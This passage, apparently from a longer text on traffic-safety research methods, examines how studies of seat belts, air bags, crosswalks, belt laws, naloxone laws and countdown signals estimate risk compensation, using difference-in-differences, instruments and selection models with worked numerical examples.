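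One assumption is that whether one driver dies is statistically independent of whether the other does, once their recorded characteristics and the severity of the crash are taken into account. The assumption is not violated if trucks tend to hit trucks or drunk drivers tend to hit sober ones. It fails if drivers with similar unrecorded weaknesses tend to hit each other, for example if frail drivers tend to collide with other frail drivers near a retirement village. Levitt and Porter did not use deaths in the same vehicle because people who travel together have too much in common that the file does not record.

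The other assumption is that, among crashes that killed someone in the other vehicle and have the same recorded characteristics, severity is independent of belt use. The method overestimates the belt's protection if cautious people wear belts and also have milder crashes, and underestimates it if belts make people drive harder and crash more violently. Levitt and Porter try to prevent both errors by controlling for age, sex, past driving offences, vehicle weight, time of day, speed limit and other details, but they can't control for everything.

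When belts make people drive harder, the estimate of the engineering effect includes part of the behavioural response. Suppose a belt halves the risk of death in any given crash, but belted drivers have crashes that are 20% more deadly and 10% more frequent. Levitt and Porter's method would put the belt's effectiveness at 1 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 40%. Deaths per mile would fall by 1 − 0.5 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 34%. The true f is 0.34 / 0.50 − 1 = −0.32, but using the measured effectiveness would give 0.34 / 0.40 − 1 = −0.15, which misses about half the response. Evans's method is less open to this error because the passenger was in the same crash as the driver.

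### What Levitt and Porter found

Levitt and Porter's data covered front-seat occupants in two-vehicle crashes recorded in FARS from 1994 to 1997. The full sample had about 40,000 people, and the restricted sample had 20,000. Belt and air-bag records were poor. For many models with standard air bags, fewer than half the reports mentioned an air bag, so they treated a model as having air bags if more than 10% of its records did. The table gives their estimates of the reduction in the risk of death, with negative numbers for an increase.

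| | Cars, all fatal crashes | Cars, death in other vehicle | Light trucks and vans, all fatal crashes | Light trucks and vans, death in other vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belts, direct frontal | 33% | 50% | 51% | 64% |
| Belts, partly frontal | 28% | 59% | 52% | 71% |
| Belts, not frontal | 21% | 70% | 48% | 76% |
| Air bags, direct frontal | 18% | 16% | 13% | 17% |
| Air bags, partly frontal | 13% | 6% | 18% | 13% |
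| Air bags, not frontal | −1% | −16% | 13% | −15% |

After the correction, belts cut the risk of death by well over half in most types of crash. Air bags cut it by about 16% in direct frontal crashes, but their estimated effect in other crashes is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Weighted by the mix of all fatal crashes, the reduction from air bags is about 9%. In the version published in 2001, Levitt and Porter estimate that saving a life costs about $30,000 with belts and $1.8 million with air bags.

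The air-bag result has good support. Cummings, McKnight and colleagues (2002), in *Association of driver air bags with driver fatality*, compared drivers with front passengers in 51,031 vehicles. They found that air bags were associated with an 8% lower risk of driver death overall (uncertainty range 4% to 12%) and a 16% lower risk in frontal crashes. Leaving belt use out of the analysis did not change the overall figure, so false reports of belt use are unlikely to have distorted it.

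The belt result is less secure. The crashes date from the years when survivors were over-reporting belt use, and 91% of the people in the restricted sample survived. Kahane found that, before the belt laws, belts in cars cut deaths by 64% in single-vehicle crashes, where cars often roll over, but by only 35% in crashes involving several vehicles. Levitt and Porter studied only two-vehicle crashes, so their figures for cars should be lower than NHTSA's 45%, but they range from 50% to 70%. The early data contain few belted deaths and the 35% is imprecise, but false reports probably explain much of the gap.

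Cummings and colleagues, who estimate that belts cut the risk of death by 65%, doubt that the survivors in their data often lied about wearing one. Most of these survivors were seriously hurt and all were sitting next to someone dead or dying, so rescuers could often see whether they were belted, and they had more pressing worries than a fine. This argument is weaker for Levitt and Porter's data, where a survivor may have been unhurt in a car in which nobody died.

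Levitt and Porter offer their own check. If belts are 60% effective, the numbers of belted and unbelted dead in 1997 imply that 58% of front-seat occupants wore belts, which matches roadside counts. If belts are 45% effective, the same deaths imply that about 50% wore them. That is also plausible, because in the recorder data that Kahane studied, belt use among drivers who crashed was typically 14 points below the roadside figure. The check therefore does not show whether 45% or 60% is correct.

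### Protection is only half of the net effect

Even a perfect estimate of this kind describes what happens after a crash has begun. Deaths on the road depend on more than that:

deaths = miles driven × crashes per mile × deaths per crash

Belts and air bags act on deaths per crash. Drivers can respond in ways that change both deaths per crash and the number of crashes, but a comparison of people who have already crashed does not show whether crashes have become more frequent. Evans notes that the way people drive changes the number of crashes in a double pair comparison but should not systematically change the ratios. This helps researchers estimate the engineering effect, but it means that the ratios cannot show how much more often people crashed. Cummings and colleagues say that their study cannot address whether air bags affect the risk of crashing.

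The less a safety feature protects people, the smaller the rise in crashes needed to cancel its benefit. If belts cut deaths per crash by 45%, drivers would have to crash 82% more often to cancel the benefit, and a change that large would be obvious. For air bags, Evans warned, a rise of about a tenth would be enough.

Air bags could also lose their benefit if people wore seat belts less, even with no change in driving. Levitt and Porter calculated that air bags would increase deaths overall if one in six belt wearers stopped buckling up out of misplaced trust in the air bag. If 60% of people wear belts and belts cut the risk of death by 60%, the average risk is 0.64 of an unbelted person's. If a sixth of the wearers stop, it rises to 0.70, an increase of about 9%, which is roughly the reduction air bags provide. Levitt and Porter found no sign of this response in earlier survey research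 or in their own data.

### Counting the people who cross

FARS does not record how far people drove either. Bruce Herms's 1972 crosswalk study, which Evans classed as a backfire, shows how misleading a comparison can be without exposure data. Herms compared painted and unpainted crosswalks at 400 junctions in San Diego. (In most American states, a crossing place at a junction is legally a crosswalk even without paint.) According to the City of Jordan's *When Is a Crosswalk Unsafe*, each junction had one of each kind, and none had traffic lights or four-way stop signs.

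The risk per pedestrian was about twice as high in painted crosswalks as in unpainted ones. Drivers struck 5.7 times as many pedestrians in the painted crosswalks (177 against 31) and killed six times as many (18 against 3), but about two and a half times as many people crossed there (5.7 / 2.5 = 2.3). At the unpainted rate, drivers would have hit about 78 people in the painted crosswalks. The City of Jordan also cites a study in Long Beach that found eight times as many pedestrian accidents at junctions with painted crosswalks, but does not say how many people crossed there. If eight times as many did, the risk per pedestrian was the same with or without paint.

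The counts do not record who was crossing. If parents tell children to use the painted side, or slow walkers prefer it, the rate there could be higher without anyone taking less care. In the chapter on the Science Serving Society website, Evans nevertheless called the study well executed and suggested that paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behaviour did not justify. The counts cannot confirm this, because they do not record what pedestrians felt or whether they looked before stepping out. Streetsblog's *Traffic Engineers Still Rely on a Flawed 1970s Study to Refuse Crosswalks* (2016) reports that the phrase "false sense of security" still appears in the guidelines of Washington State and of Stockton, California.

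The Federal Highway Administration later compared 1,000 painted crosswalks with 1,000 matched unpainted ones over five years, recording traffic, pedestrian numbers, lanes and speed limits. On two-lane roads, the paint made no difference to the rate at which drivers hit pedestrians. On busy roads with more lanes, painted crosswalks without other improvements had a higher rate than unpainted ones. If paint simply made people careless, the rate should have risen on the two-lane roads too. A car that stops in the nearest lane can hide a pedestrian from a driver in the next, which would raise the rate on wide roads even if everyone crossed with the usual care. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Safety Effects of Marked Versus Unmarked Crosswalks at Uncontrolled Locations* acknowledges that the ideal study would have removed every crosswalk in several cities and then painted a random selection,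 but concerns about liability prevented this.

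## Laws and rules as natural experiments

Governments often change safety rules, and a new rule can serve a similar purpose to an experiment that cities would not run, such as removing crosswalks at random. Researchers call it a natural experiment when an event outside their control, such as a new law, gives a feature to some people and not to comparable others. Studies of laws usually count every death in a state or country, which avoids the selection problem in crash files. The count falls both when drivers avoid a crash and when everyone survives one. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that research on such totals can identify causes, while research on crash reports alone cannot.

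### Peltzman's projection

Peltzman's study, which made risk compensation famous, had no comparison group. The first American car safety standards, in the mid-1960s, covered seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. They applied to the whole country, so Peltzman could not compare states with and without them. He used earlier years to predict what would have happened otherwise.

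Using data that began in 1947, he fitted an equation to the years before the standards:

log(death rate) = constant + b₁ × log(income) + b₂ × log(speed) + … + time trend

The other variables were drinking, the share of young drivers and the cost of an accident. He then put the values for later years, up to 1972, into the same equation to calculate the death rate that the old relationships implied. His estimate of the net effect was the gap between this rate and the actual one.

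Peltzman wrote in 1975 that he was most confident that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", a line quoted at the start of the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). Engineering studies had implied that deaths would be 20% higher without the devices, an engineering effect of about 17% (1 − 1/1.2). Since Peltzman found a net effect of zero, f is −1.

His evidence for a shift in deaths from drivers to pedestrians was a time series, which also suggested that nonfatal crashes had increased. The pedestrian deaths mattered to his argument because a padded dashboard does nothing for pedestrians, so if cars kill more of them after it is introduced, someone's behaviour may have changed.

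A projection can easily be wrong by more than 17%. Suppose something missing from the equation was raising the death rate by 2.5% a year. After seven years, the rate without the standards would have been 19% above the projection. If the standards cut that rate by 17%, the actual rate would be 0.83 × 1.19 = 0.99 of the projection, and the standards would seem to have had no effect.

In Joksch and Peltzman (1976), *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, which includes a reply, Joksch rebuilt Peltzman's time-series equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. Some variables were arbitrary, some were correlated with each other, and important factors were missing. Peltzman's comparisons between states also disagreed with his time-series results on important factors.

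Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected both Peltzman's theory and his statistics, and cited data that Peltzman had not considered. Motorcyclists count as people outside the car, so a boom in motorcycling adds to deaths outside cars even if car drivers behave as before. When Robertson allowed for motorcycles and removed proxy measures that distorted the results, the model showed that regulation had reduced deaths. Pedestrian deaths had not changed.

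Peltzman published replies to both critics. In an interview with Chris Strong for *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (2016), he called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He maintained that his critics accepted the theory of an offsetting response and disagreed only about its size.

Other researchers re-estimated the size of the offset with the same general approach. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, showed that reasonable changes to the model altered Peltzman's result, and they estimated that the standards saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model on richer data and found little or no offset.

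*Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) extended the series to 1981 and, as Vrolix describes, added variables for the average weight of cars and the shares of driving done by trucks, on rural roads and on limited-access highways. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists showed some offsetting behaviour, but they rose much less than deaths inside cars fell. Crandall and Graham concluded that the engineering effects "appear to swamp the behavioural responses".

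The first Peltzman estimate and the later ones used much the same national data. The data cover only the United States, which introduced the standards once, so the estimated effect depends on how the analyst models everything else that changed in the same years.

### Adding a place that did not change

When a law takes effect in one state but not in another, researchers can use the second state to estimate the changes that would have happened without the law. This method is called difference-in-differences. The invented figures below are car-occupant deaths per billion miles, and only State A passes a seat-belt law.

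| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (law) | 20.0 | 17.0 | −3.0 |
| State B (no law) | 18.0 | 17.1 | −0.9 |

Deaths in State A fell by 3.0, or 15%, after the law, but this before-and-after comparison overstates the law's effect because deaths also fell by 0.9 in State B, which had no law. Subtracting 0.9 from 3.0 leaves a fall of 2.1 due to the law. Without the law, deaths in State A would have been 20.0 − 0.9 = 19.1, so the law cut deaths by 2.1 / 19.1, or 11%.

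To calculate f, suppose that belts cut the risk of death by 45% and that belt use in State A rose from 20% to 50%. The average risk should then fall from 0.91 to 0.775 of an unbelted person's risk, a cut of 15%, and f is about −0.26. This could happen without drivers becoming careless. If the most dangerous drivers ignore the law, the people who newly buckle up are safer drivers than those who stay unbelted, so the expected cut of 15% was too high.

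The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that deaths in the two states would have changed by the same amount without the law. Nobody can observe whether this is true, because State A did pass the law. Researchers check whether deaths in the two states moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable but not proven. It could still fail if State A passed the law after an unusually deadly year, because the next year would probably have been better anyway, or if the state started a campaign against drunk driving in the same month.

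The result also depends on whether "the same amount" means the same number or the same percentage. Suppose pedestrian deaths per billion miles fall from 6.0 to 5.4 in a state with a new law and from 2.0 to 1.8 in a state without one. Both rates fell by 10%, so the law seems to have had no effect in percentage terms, but in absolute terms it seems to have prevented 0.4 deaths per billion miles. A similar discrepancy appears in the American research on belt laws.

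Researchers can use this method to study driving behaviour as well as deaths. *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking* compared drivers in Newfoundland before and after a belt law with drivers in Nova Scotia, who had no new law and whose belt use did not change. The quality of driving in Newfoundland changed very little relative to Nova Scotia, except that Newfoundland drivers became slower on four-lane expressways, the opposite of what risk compensation predicts.

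Vrolix describes an analysis by Harvey and Durbin of Britain's seat belt law of January 1983. They modelled monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984, allowing for car traffic, petrol prices and the season. After the law, casualties fell by 23% among car drivers but rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin were cautious about the cause, because the law applied to the whole country at once, which left no good comparison, and something else might have harmed pedestrians and cyclists that year.

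Later researchers looked for a comparison group within Britain. Adams compared pedestrian and cyclist injuries caused by vehicles the law covered with those caused by vehicles it did not, and found a shift towards the covered vehicles. When Shannon and Szatmari reanalysed the same British data, allowing for the distance each kind of vehicle travelled, part of the increase disappeared. Dulisse, who also used these figures, argued that both analyses had included irrelevant data and that the figures were consistent with 7% to 13% more injuries among pedestrians and cyclists.

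### Seat-belt laws in the United States

American states gave researchers many more comparisons. New York's belt law took effect in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had passed one. Under primary enforcement, the police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Under secondary enforcement, they can fine the driver only after stopping the car for another offence.

With many states and years, researchers usually replace the two-state subtraction with a regression:

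deaths per mile = state effect + year effect + δ × law + other factors

The state effect absorbs permanent differences between states, such as mountain roads, and the year effect absorbs changes that affect all states at once, such as safer new cars. The number of interest, δ, is the change in deaths when a state has the law.

In 1991, William Evans (not Leonard Evans) and John Graham published an analysis of this kind covering all 50 states from 1975 to 1987. Belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8%, in line with engineers' predictions. In states with secondary enforcement, however, deaths rose by 3.4% among motorcyclists, 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. Evans and Graham called the evidence of harm to these groups weak. The pattern is also odd if risk compensation caused it, because weaker enforcement persuades fewer people to wear belts and so should change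 driving behaviour less.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, combined data on traffic deaths from 1983 to 1997 with records of how many people in each state wore belts. Most earlier researchers lacked these records, which states collect by posting observers at junctions.

A raw comparison of belt use and deaths is misleading, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous or the weather is bad. In Cohen and Einav's version, going from no belt use to full belt use was associated with 2.6 more occupant deaths per billion miles. After they adjusted for permanent differences between states, it was associated with 2.7 fewer. But this adjustment doesn't account for changes in danger within a state over time, and errors in measuring belt use push the estimate towards zero.

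They therefore used the laws as an instrument, meaning something that changes belt use but affects deaths in no other way. The calculation uses only the part of belt use that the laws explain:

effect of belt use on deaths = effect of the law on deaths / effect of the law on belt use

Primary enforcement raised belt use by about 22 percentage points and cut occupant deaths by 1.2 per billion miles. Dividing 1.2 by 0.22 gives 5.5 fewer deaths per billion miles if everyone wore a belt than if no one did. Secondary enforcement raised belt use by only 11 points. Cohen and Einav's full estimate, which draws on both kinds of law, was 5.2, about twice the figure without the laws as an instrument.

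The laws are a valid instrument for belt use only if their timing is unrelated to trends in deaths. Cohen and Einav found no sign that rising deaths had prompted states to act, and a government survey attributed the timing mainly to legislative calendars and politics. The laws must also affect deaths only through belts. If a state launched a general road-safety campaign alongside its law, the estimate would count the campaign's benefits as benefits of belts.

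Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, whereas NHTSA estimated 5,536. Cohen and Einav attribute the gap to NHTSA's calculation, which was based on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes. That differs from the belt use that observers record at junctions. If they are right, treating NHTSA's figure as the engineering effect would exaggerate the behavioural response, putting f between −0.73 and −0.46.

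### Deaths outside the car

Cohen and Einav tested directly for a change in driver behaviour by looking at deaths among people whom seat belts cannot protect, such as pedestrians and cyclists. If a belt law raises these deaths, drivers have probably become less careful. Harm to people a safety feature does not protect is called third-party harm, and measuring it has been the standard test for risk compensation since Peltzman.

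In the raw comparison, deaths outside the car were higher where more people wore belts, which earlier researchers had read as a sign of compensation. When Cohen and Einav added state effects and the instrument, the association was too small to distinguish from zero. They found the same when they counted only pedestrians and when they used police-reported accidents from 17 states.

But the estimates are not precise enough to rule out a response. In the percentage version, doubling belt use, which is roughly what happened between the years before the laws and 1998, is estimated to reduce deaths outside the car by 3%, with an uncertainty range from about an 18% fall to a 14% rise. The 8.7% rise in pedestrian deaths that Evans and Graham reported is within that range.

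One of Cohen and Einav's checks gave a different answer. When they related deaths directly to the laws, primary enforcement was associated with a rise of nearly 9% in deaths among people outside the car if they measured the change in percentages, but no rise if they measured it in deaths per mile. They could not explain the rise, and doubted that careless driving was responsible, because belt use itself was not associated with one.

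Even a real increase of that size would cancel only a little of the benefit. In the period that Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 people inside vehicles and 5,000 outside them died each year. If a law cuts deaths inside by 8%, it saves 2,800 people a year, while a 10% rise in deaths outside adds 500 deaths. Deaths outside would have to rise by 56% to cancel the gain. Third-party harm is therefore a useful sign that behaviour has changed, and it matters morally because the victims did not choose the risk, but researchers can learn little about f from it unless they also count the deaths inside.

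The test can miss a real change in driving or suggest one that didn't happen. Drivers who speed on empty roads at night mostly endanger themselves and their passengers, so pedestrian deaths may not change. Deaths also rise if more people walk or cycle, and Cohen and Einav had no data on how much people did either.

### When laws arrive at different dates

In 2021, Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that when states adopt a law at different dates, a regression with state and year effects also compares states that are just adopting the law with states that already have it. If the law's effect is still changing in the early states, this distorts the estimate. Researchers had believed for years that the regression gave a sensible average of the effects in every state.

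In the example below, two states adopt a seat-belt law, one in year 2 and the other in year 3. Without the law, deaths per billion miles would have stayed at 20 in both. The law prevents 1 death per billion miles in its first year and 3 in its second, perhaps because people take time to get used to wearing belts.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early state | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Late state | 20 | 20 | 19 |

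Between years 1 and 2, deaths fall by 1 in the early state and not at all in the late one, which correctly gives a saving of 1. Between years 2 and 3, deaths fall by 1 in the late state, which has just adopted the law, but by 2 in the early state, so the comparison implies that the late state's law caused an extra death. The regression averages the two comparisons and gives an effect of zero, although the law saved lives in every year it was in force.

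Risk compensation could produce the opposite error. Suppose the law saves 3 deaths per billion miles in its first year but only 1 in its second, because drivers become bolder. The early state then has 20, 17 and 19 deaths, and the late state 20, 20 and 17. The regression now estimates a saving of 4, more than the law achieved in any year. It overestimates the saving because it compares the late state, when its law begins, with the early state, where deaths are rising.

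Newer methods avoid using early adopters in this way. They compare each group of states that adopted in the same year with states that never had the law or did not yet have it, estimate the effect separately for each year since adoption, and then average the estimates. Sun and Abraham published one such method in 2021, and Callaway and Sant'Anna published another.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, used these methods to reassess Cohen and Einav's results. They reproduced the original estimates, then added data from 1998 to 2019, when 21 states moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Across the old and new methods, primary enforcement cut occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. The estimated effect of secondary enforcement fell almost to zero with Sun and Abraham's method.

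They also traced the effect year by year. Before primary enforcement began, deaths in adopting states followed the same path as elsewhere, as the parallel-trends assumption requires. Using Sun and Abraham's method, they estimated that occupant deaths were about 4% lower in the law's first year, a difference that could be due to chance, and 8% lower after four or more years. If drivers had slowly become bolder, the benefit should have faded.

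Most of their estimates showed no change in deaths outside the car. When they gave larger weight to more populous states, however, a switch from secondary to primary enforcement was associated with more of these deaths in three of four versions. The unexplained rise that Cohen and Einav found after primary enforcement was no longer statistically significant once the data ran to 2019. The finding on third parties depends on the analyst's choices, unlike the finding on occupants, which holds under nearly all of them.

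The comparison group is also imperfect. Almost every state has some belt law, so Anderson and colleagues compared states that adopted a particular kind of law with states that never adopted that kind, many of which had another. They got similar results when they shortened the period so that states with no belt law at all could serve as the comparison.

### Naloxone laws

Researchers used the same design to study drug policy and reached opposite conclusions. Naloxone is a medicine that reverses an opioid overdose if someone gives it in time. From 2001, American states began passing laws that made it easier for people without medical training to get and use it. These laws should lower the number of deaths per overdose, but people who expect to be rescued may take more dangerous drugs or take them more often.

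Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee, in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), used the different dates on which states adopted naloxone laws to estimate the laws' effects. They found more opioid-related emergency visits and theft, no overall fall in deaths, and a 14% rise in deaths in the Midwest. Daniel Rees and colleagues, in *With a Little Help from My Friends* (2017), found that naloxone laws were associated with about 10% fewer opioid deaths and did not increase recreational use of prescription painkillers.

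Rees and colleagues used data from 1999 to 2014, when much of the experience with naloxone laws came from the few states that had passed them early, while Doleac and Mukherjee studied 2010 to 2015, when many more states were passing them. In those later years, illicit fentanyl, an opioid far stronger than heroin, was also spreading through the drug supply, reaching eastern and midwestern states before most western ones.

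Fentanyl could break the parallel-trends assumption. Suppose that opioid deaths per 100,000 people rise from 10 to 14 in states with a new law and from 10 to 12 in states without one. The difference-in-differences estimate would be that the law caused 2 extra deaths per 100,000. But if fentanyl reached only the states with the law and would have added 3 deaths per 100,000 there without the law, the law prevented 1. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing states within the same region, but fentanyl did not spread evenly within regions either.

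The choice of date also matters, because "naloxone law" covers rules that vary widely in strength. Some protect a bystander from being sued, while others let pharmacists supply the drug on their own authority. In 2019, Rahi Abouk, Rosalie Pacula and David Powell separated the laws by type and found that deaths fell after states gave pharmacists this authority, but not after they passed weaker laws. An analyst who dates a state's law from a weak early version counts the years before naloxone became easy to obtain as years with the law, which hides any benefit.

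The rise in emergency visits is also hard to interpret. Doleac and Mukherjee point out that naloxone can increase drug use in two ways: by encouraging people to take more risks, and by keeping alive people who go on using drugs. Only the first is risk compensation, and statewide totals cannot separate the two. Someone who survives one overdose and reaches hospital after another adds to the count of emergency visits without having become any less careful.

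### Signals that the wrong people read

A safety feature may also change the behaviour of people it wasn't designed for. Pedestrian countdown signals show how many seconds remain to cross the road. In *Paging Inspector Sands* (2014), Sacha Kapoor and Arvind Magesan studied the introduction of these signals in Toronto. The city installed them at different junctions at different times, so junctions still without a timer could serve as the comparison.

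Cars struck fewer pedestrians after the countdown timers were installed. But drivers could see the timers too, and collisions between cars increased enough to raise the total number of collisions at a junction by about 5%. A driver who knows that the light will change in three seconds may accelerate to get through, while the driver in front brakes. Kapoor and Magesan concluded that the city would do better to hide the countdown from drivers, for example by announcing it aloud to pedestrians.

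An evaluator who had counted only injured pedestrians would have called the timers a success. With belt laws, the people protected change their behaviour and may harm others. The timers made pedestrians safer, but drivers, for whom they were not intended, responded to the same information and hit one another more often. An evaluator has to count all types of collision to detect either harm.

### Spillovers and slow responses

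A law's effects on outsiders also bias an evaluation that uses those outsiders as the comparison group. An evaluator might compare car occupants with pedestrians to study a belt law, because pedestrians use the same roads and have no belts. Suppose the law cuts deaths by 8% among car occupants and raises them by 8.7% among pedestrians, as in Evans and Graham's estimates. An evaluator who assumes the law doesn't affect pedestrians would take the rise in their deaths as a sign that the roads had become more dangerous for everyone. The evaluator would then conclude that the law cut occupant deaths by 1 − 0.92 / 1.087, or 15%, which is nearly double the real reduction.

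Spillovers between places usually have the reverse effect. If one state's publicity leads drivers across the border to wear seat belts, deaths fall there too, and subtracting that fall from the first state's makes the law look less effective than it is. Using more distant states for comparison reduces the spillover, but their roads, weather and drug supply are less likely to follow the same trends as those in the state with the law.

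The timing of measurement can bias the result even when the comparison group is sound. An evaluator who stopped collecting data six months after Sweden switched sides of the road, before drivers' extra caution had worn off, would have credited the switch with a lasting benefit. Evans and Graham's data ended in 1987, no more than three years after the first American belt law, and they warned that any compensating behaviour might need several more years to settle. Measurement can also start too late. If advertising persuades drivers to wear belts before a law takes effect, deaths in the "before" period are already lower, and the comparison misses part of the gain.

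Cohen and Einav found that American belt use rose as soon as a law took effect and then held steady, which makes belts unusually easy to measure. Drivers have to learn by experience how a new braking system behaves, and may keep adjusting their driving for months.

Researchers can account for slow changes in behaviour by following each place for years, provided that some places still lack the feature. Maheshri and Winston regard the shortage of such differences between places as the main limit on this kind of research. When manufacturers add a device to one model after another without a law requiring it, the date a state gets the device means little, and researchers can compare its users only with people who bought a different car.

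## Comparing people who chose a feature with people who did not

American car makers began fitting air bags to one model after another in 1987, but federal law did not require them in all new cars until the 1998 model year. For about ten years, buyers who badly wanted an air bag could look for a car that had one. Those who did differed from other drivers. In the fatal two-car crashes that Levitt and Porter studied, police were 19% less likely to report that a driver with an air bag had been drinking. Drivers with air bags were also 11% less likely to have a recent speeding ticket or accident, 14% less likely to have a drink-driving conviction or a suspended licence, 12% less likely to be male and 13% less likely to be under 25.

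All these traits are associated with fatal crashes, so the drivers with air bags would probably have died less often in any car. In theory the bias could run the other way, since the most dangerous drivers have the most to gain from an air bag, but Levitt and Porter found no sign of it. Researchers can adjust for age, sex and driving record, but not for differences nobody recorded. For example, among men of the same age with the same record, the ones who care more about safety may be the ones who choose the air bag.

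An invented example shows how misleading this comparison can be. Suppose careful drivers die at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year and less careful drivers at 20, and an air bag cuts both rates by 10%. If 60% of air-bag buyers are careful but only 40% of non-buyers are, the death rates are 12.6 with air bags and 16 without. The air bag seems to cut deaths by 21%, about twice its real effect.

If the buyers also take 11% more risk, this cancels the benefit, and their death rate goes back up to 14, where it would have been without air bags. Compared with the rate of 16 among other people, this still looks like a reduction of about 13%. A researcher who knew that the engineering effect was 10% would estimate f at about 0.25 and conclude that air bags make people drive more carefully, when the true value of f is −1.

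### Modelling the purchase

Winston and colleagues tried to remove this bias by modelling who buys the feature as well as who crashes. To their equations for accidents and speed they added one for the purchase:

air bag = β × speed + influences on buying

The number β represents self-selection, since it allows fast drivers to be more or less keen on air bags than slow ones.

Because they had no speed data, Winston and colleagues then dropped speed from the model, which left this equation for accidents:

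accident = γ × air bag + other influences

Here γ is the net effect, which combines the engineering effect and the drivers' response. The data cannot separate the two, so Winston and colleagues could infer anything about f only by using an outside engineering estimate.

Dropping speed also puts a driver's unrecorded habits into the unexplained part of both remaining equations, so the model lets those two parts be correlated. Separating the air bag's effect from the buyer's habits then requires instruments, which are things that affect whether someone buys an air bag but not whether they crash. Winston and colleagues used insurance discounts for air bags and whether the driver had owned another vehicle with one.

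Previous ownership is a doubtful instrument. Someone may have bought an air bag earlier because they were careful, and careful people crash less. If so, the correction leaves some of the bias it was meant to remove.

The correction may not have mattered much here. Winston and colleagues found in a test that the unexplained parts of their equations are correlated, but the two correlations that stand out are between collisions and injuries, and between buying air bags and buying antilock brakes. The correlations between buying either feature and having an accident are all small and could be due to chance. When they left the correction out, they again found no significant effect.

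Air-bag buyers do not fit the description "safety-conscious" very neatly. Married people and people with some college education were more likely to have air bags. Men were too, although the air-bag drivers in Levitt and Porter's study were less likely to be male. People with young children were less likely to have air bags, perhaps because early ones could injure small passengers.

### What 16 injuries can show

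A marketing firm surveyed licensed drivers in Washington State, choosing roughly equal numbers who had and had not been in an accident between 1992 and 1996. About a third of the people it approached replied. The researchers matched the answers to the state's accident records. Of the 1,307 drivers in the data, 271 switched to a car with an air bag during the period and 270 to one with antilock brakes.

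Neither feature had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers had offset the extra safety by driving faster or more aggressively. But their original sample had only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. The share of cars with air bags rose from 12% to 32% over the period, averaging about 22%. If air bags made no difference, about 3.5 of the 16 accidents should have involved a car with air bags, compared with about 2.9 if air bags cut such accidents by 20%, and no method can reliably detect a difference of less than one accident.

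Any estimate would differ with another sample of drivers, and the standard error measures how much it would typically vary. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If researchers calculated such intervals for many studies, about 95% of them would contain the true value. By the usual standard, an effect is statistically insignificant when its 95% interval includes zero.

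Winston and colleagues estimated that air bags cut the chance of an evident injury or worse by about 20%, with a standard error of 25%. The 95% interval runs from a 69% reduction to a 29% increase, so the estimate is consistent with air bags having no effect and with their preventing half of all such injuries.

The value of f depends on which engineering prediction is compared with this estimate, and the paper gives two. In setting out the theory, Winston and colleagues say that NHTSA predicted a cut of 20% in injuries and up to 40% in deaths. When they interpret their result, they give the prediction for injuries as up to 40%. With 20%, f is 0, meaning drivers did not respond at all. With 40%, f is −0.5. With the 20% prediction, the confidence interval for f runs from about −2.5 to 2.5. They acknowledge in a footnote that their data cannot rule out partial offsetting, complete offsetting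 or no offsetting.

Collisions are a better test of the claim about speed. An air bag does nothing until the car hits something, so it can change the number of collisions only by changing how people drive. There were also far more collisions to study, with 630 accidents in the sample that caused only damage or a possible injury. If drivers with air bags drove faster, they should have had more of these accidents. The estimate suggests they had fewer, but it is only slightly larger than its standard error and could be due to chance.

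Winston and colleagues also note that the death rate per mile stayed fairly constant after 1992, in Washington and nationally, while air bags and antilock brakes spread and average speeds rose. This adds little to their evidence, because if an air bag cuts deaths by about 10%, fitting one to another 20% of cars lowers total deaths by only 2%, which normal variation would hide. Drivers could also have sped up for other reasons, such as the repeal of the national 55 mph limit in 1995.

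The researchers got the same result when they studied only people who had switched to a car with one of the features. Following the same person over time removes lasting differences between people, but it can introduce a new bias. A driver who wrecks an old car often replaces it with a newer one that has an air bag. That driver's record shows a crash before the air bag and probably none after it, even if neither the air bag nor the driver's habits caused the change.

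### Cars that steer and brake

Buyers now face a similar choice over partial driving automation, also called Level 2, such as Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise. These systems steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must keep watching the road. IIHS reported that more than half of the model lines sold in the United States in 2023 offered one. In 2021 its data affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), found that Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer insurance claims for damage to other people's property. Rogues that also had partial automation showed no further reduction.

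The main problem with HLDI's claims data is that they do not record what kind of road the crash happened on or whether the system was switched on. Drivers mostly use partial automation on motorways, and many claims are for minor bumps at low speed, so the data could hide a real benefit. Small numbers are less of a problem, because the claims come from insurers covering 85% of private passenger vehicles in the country.

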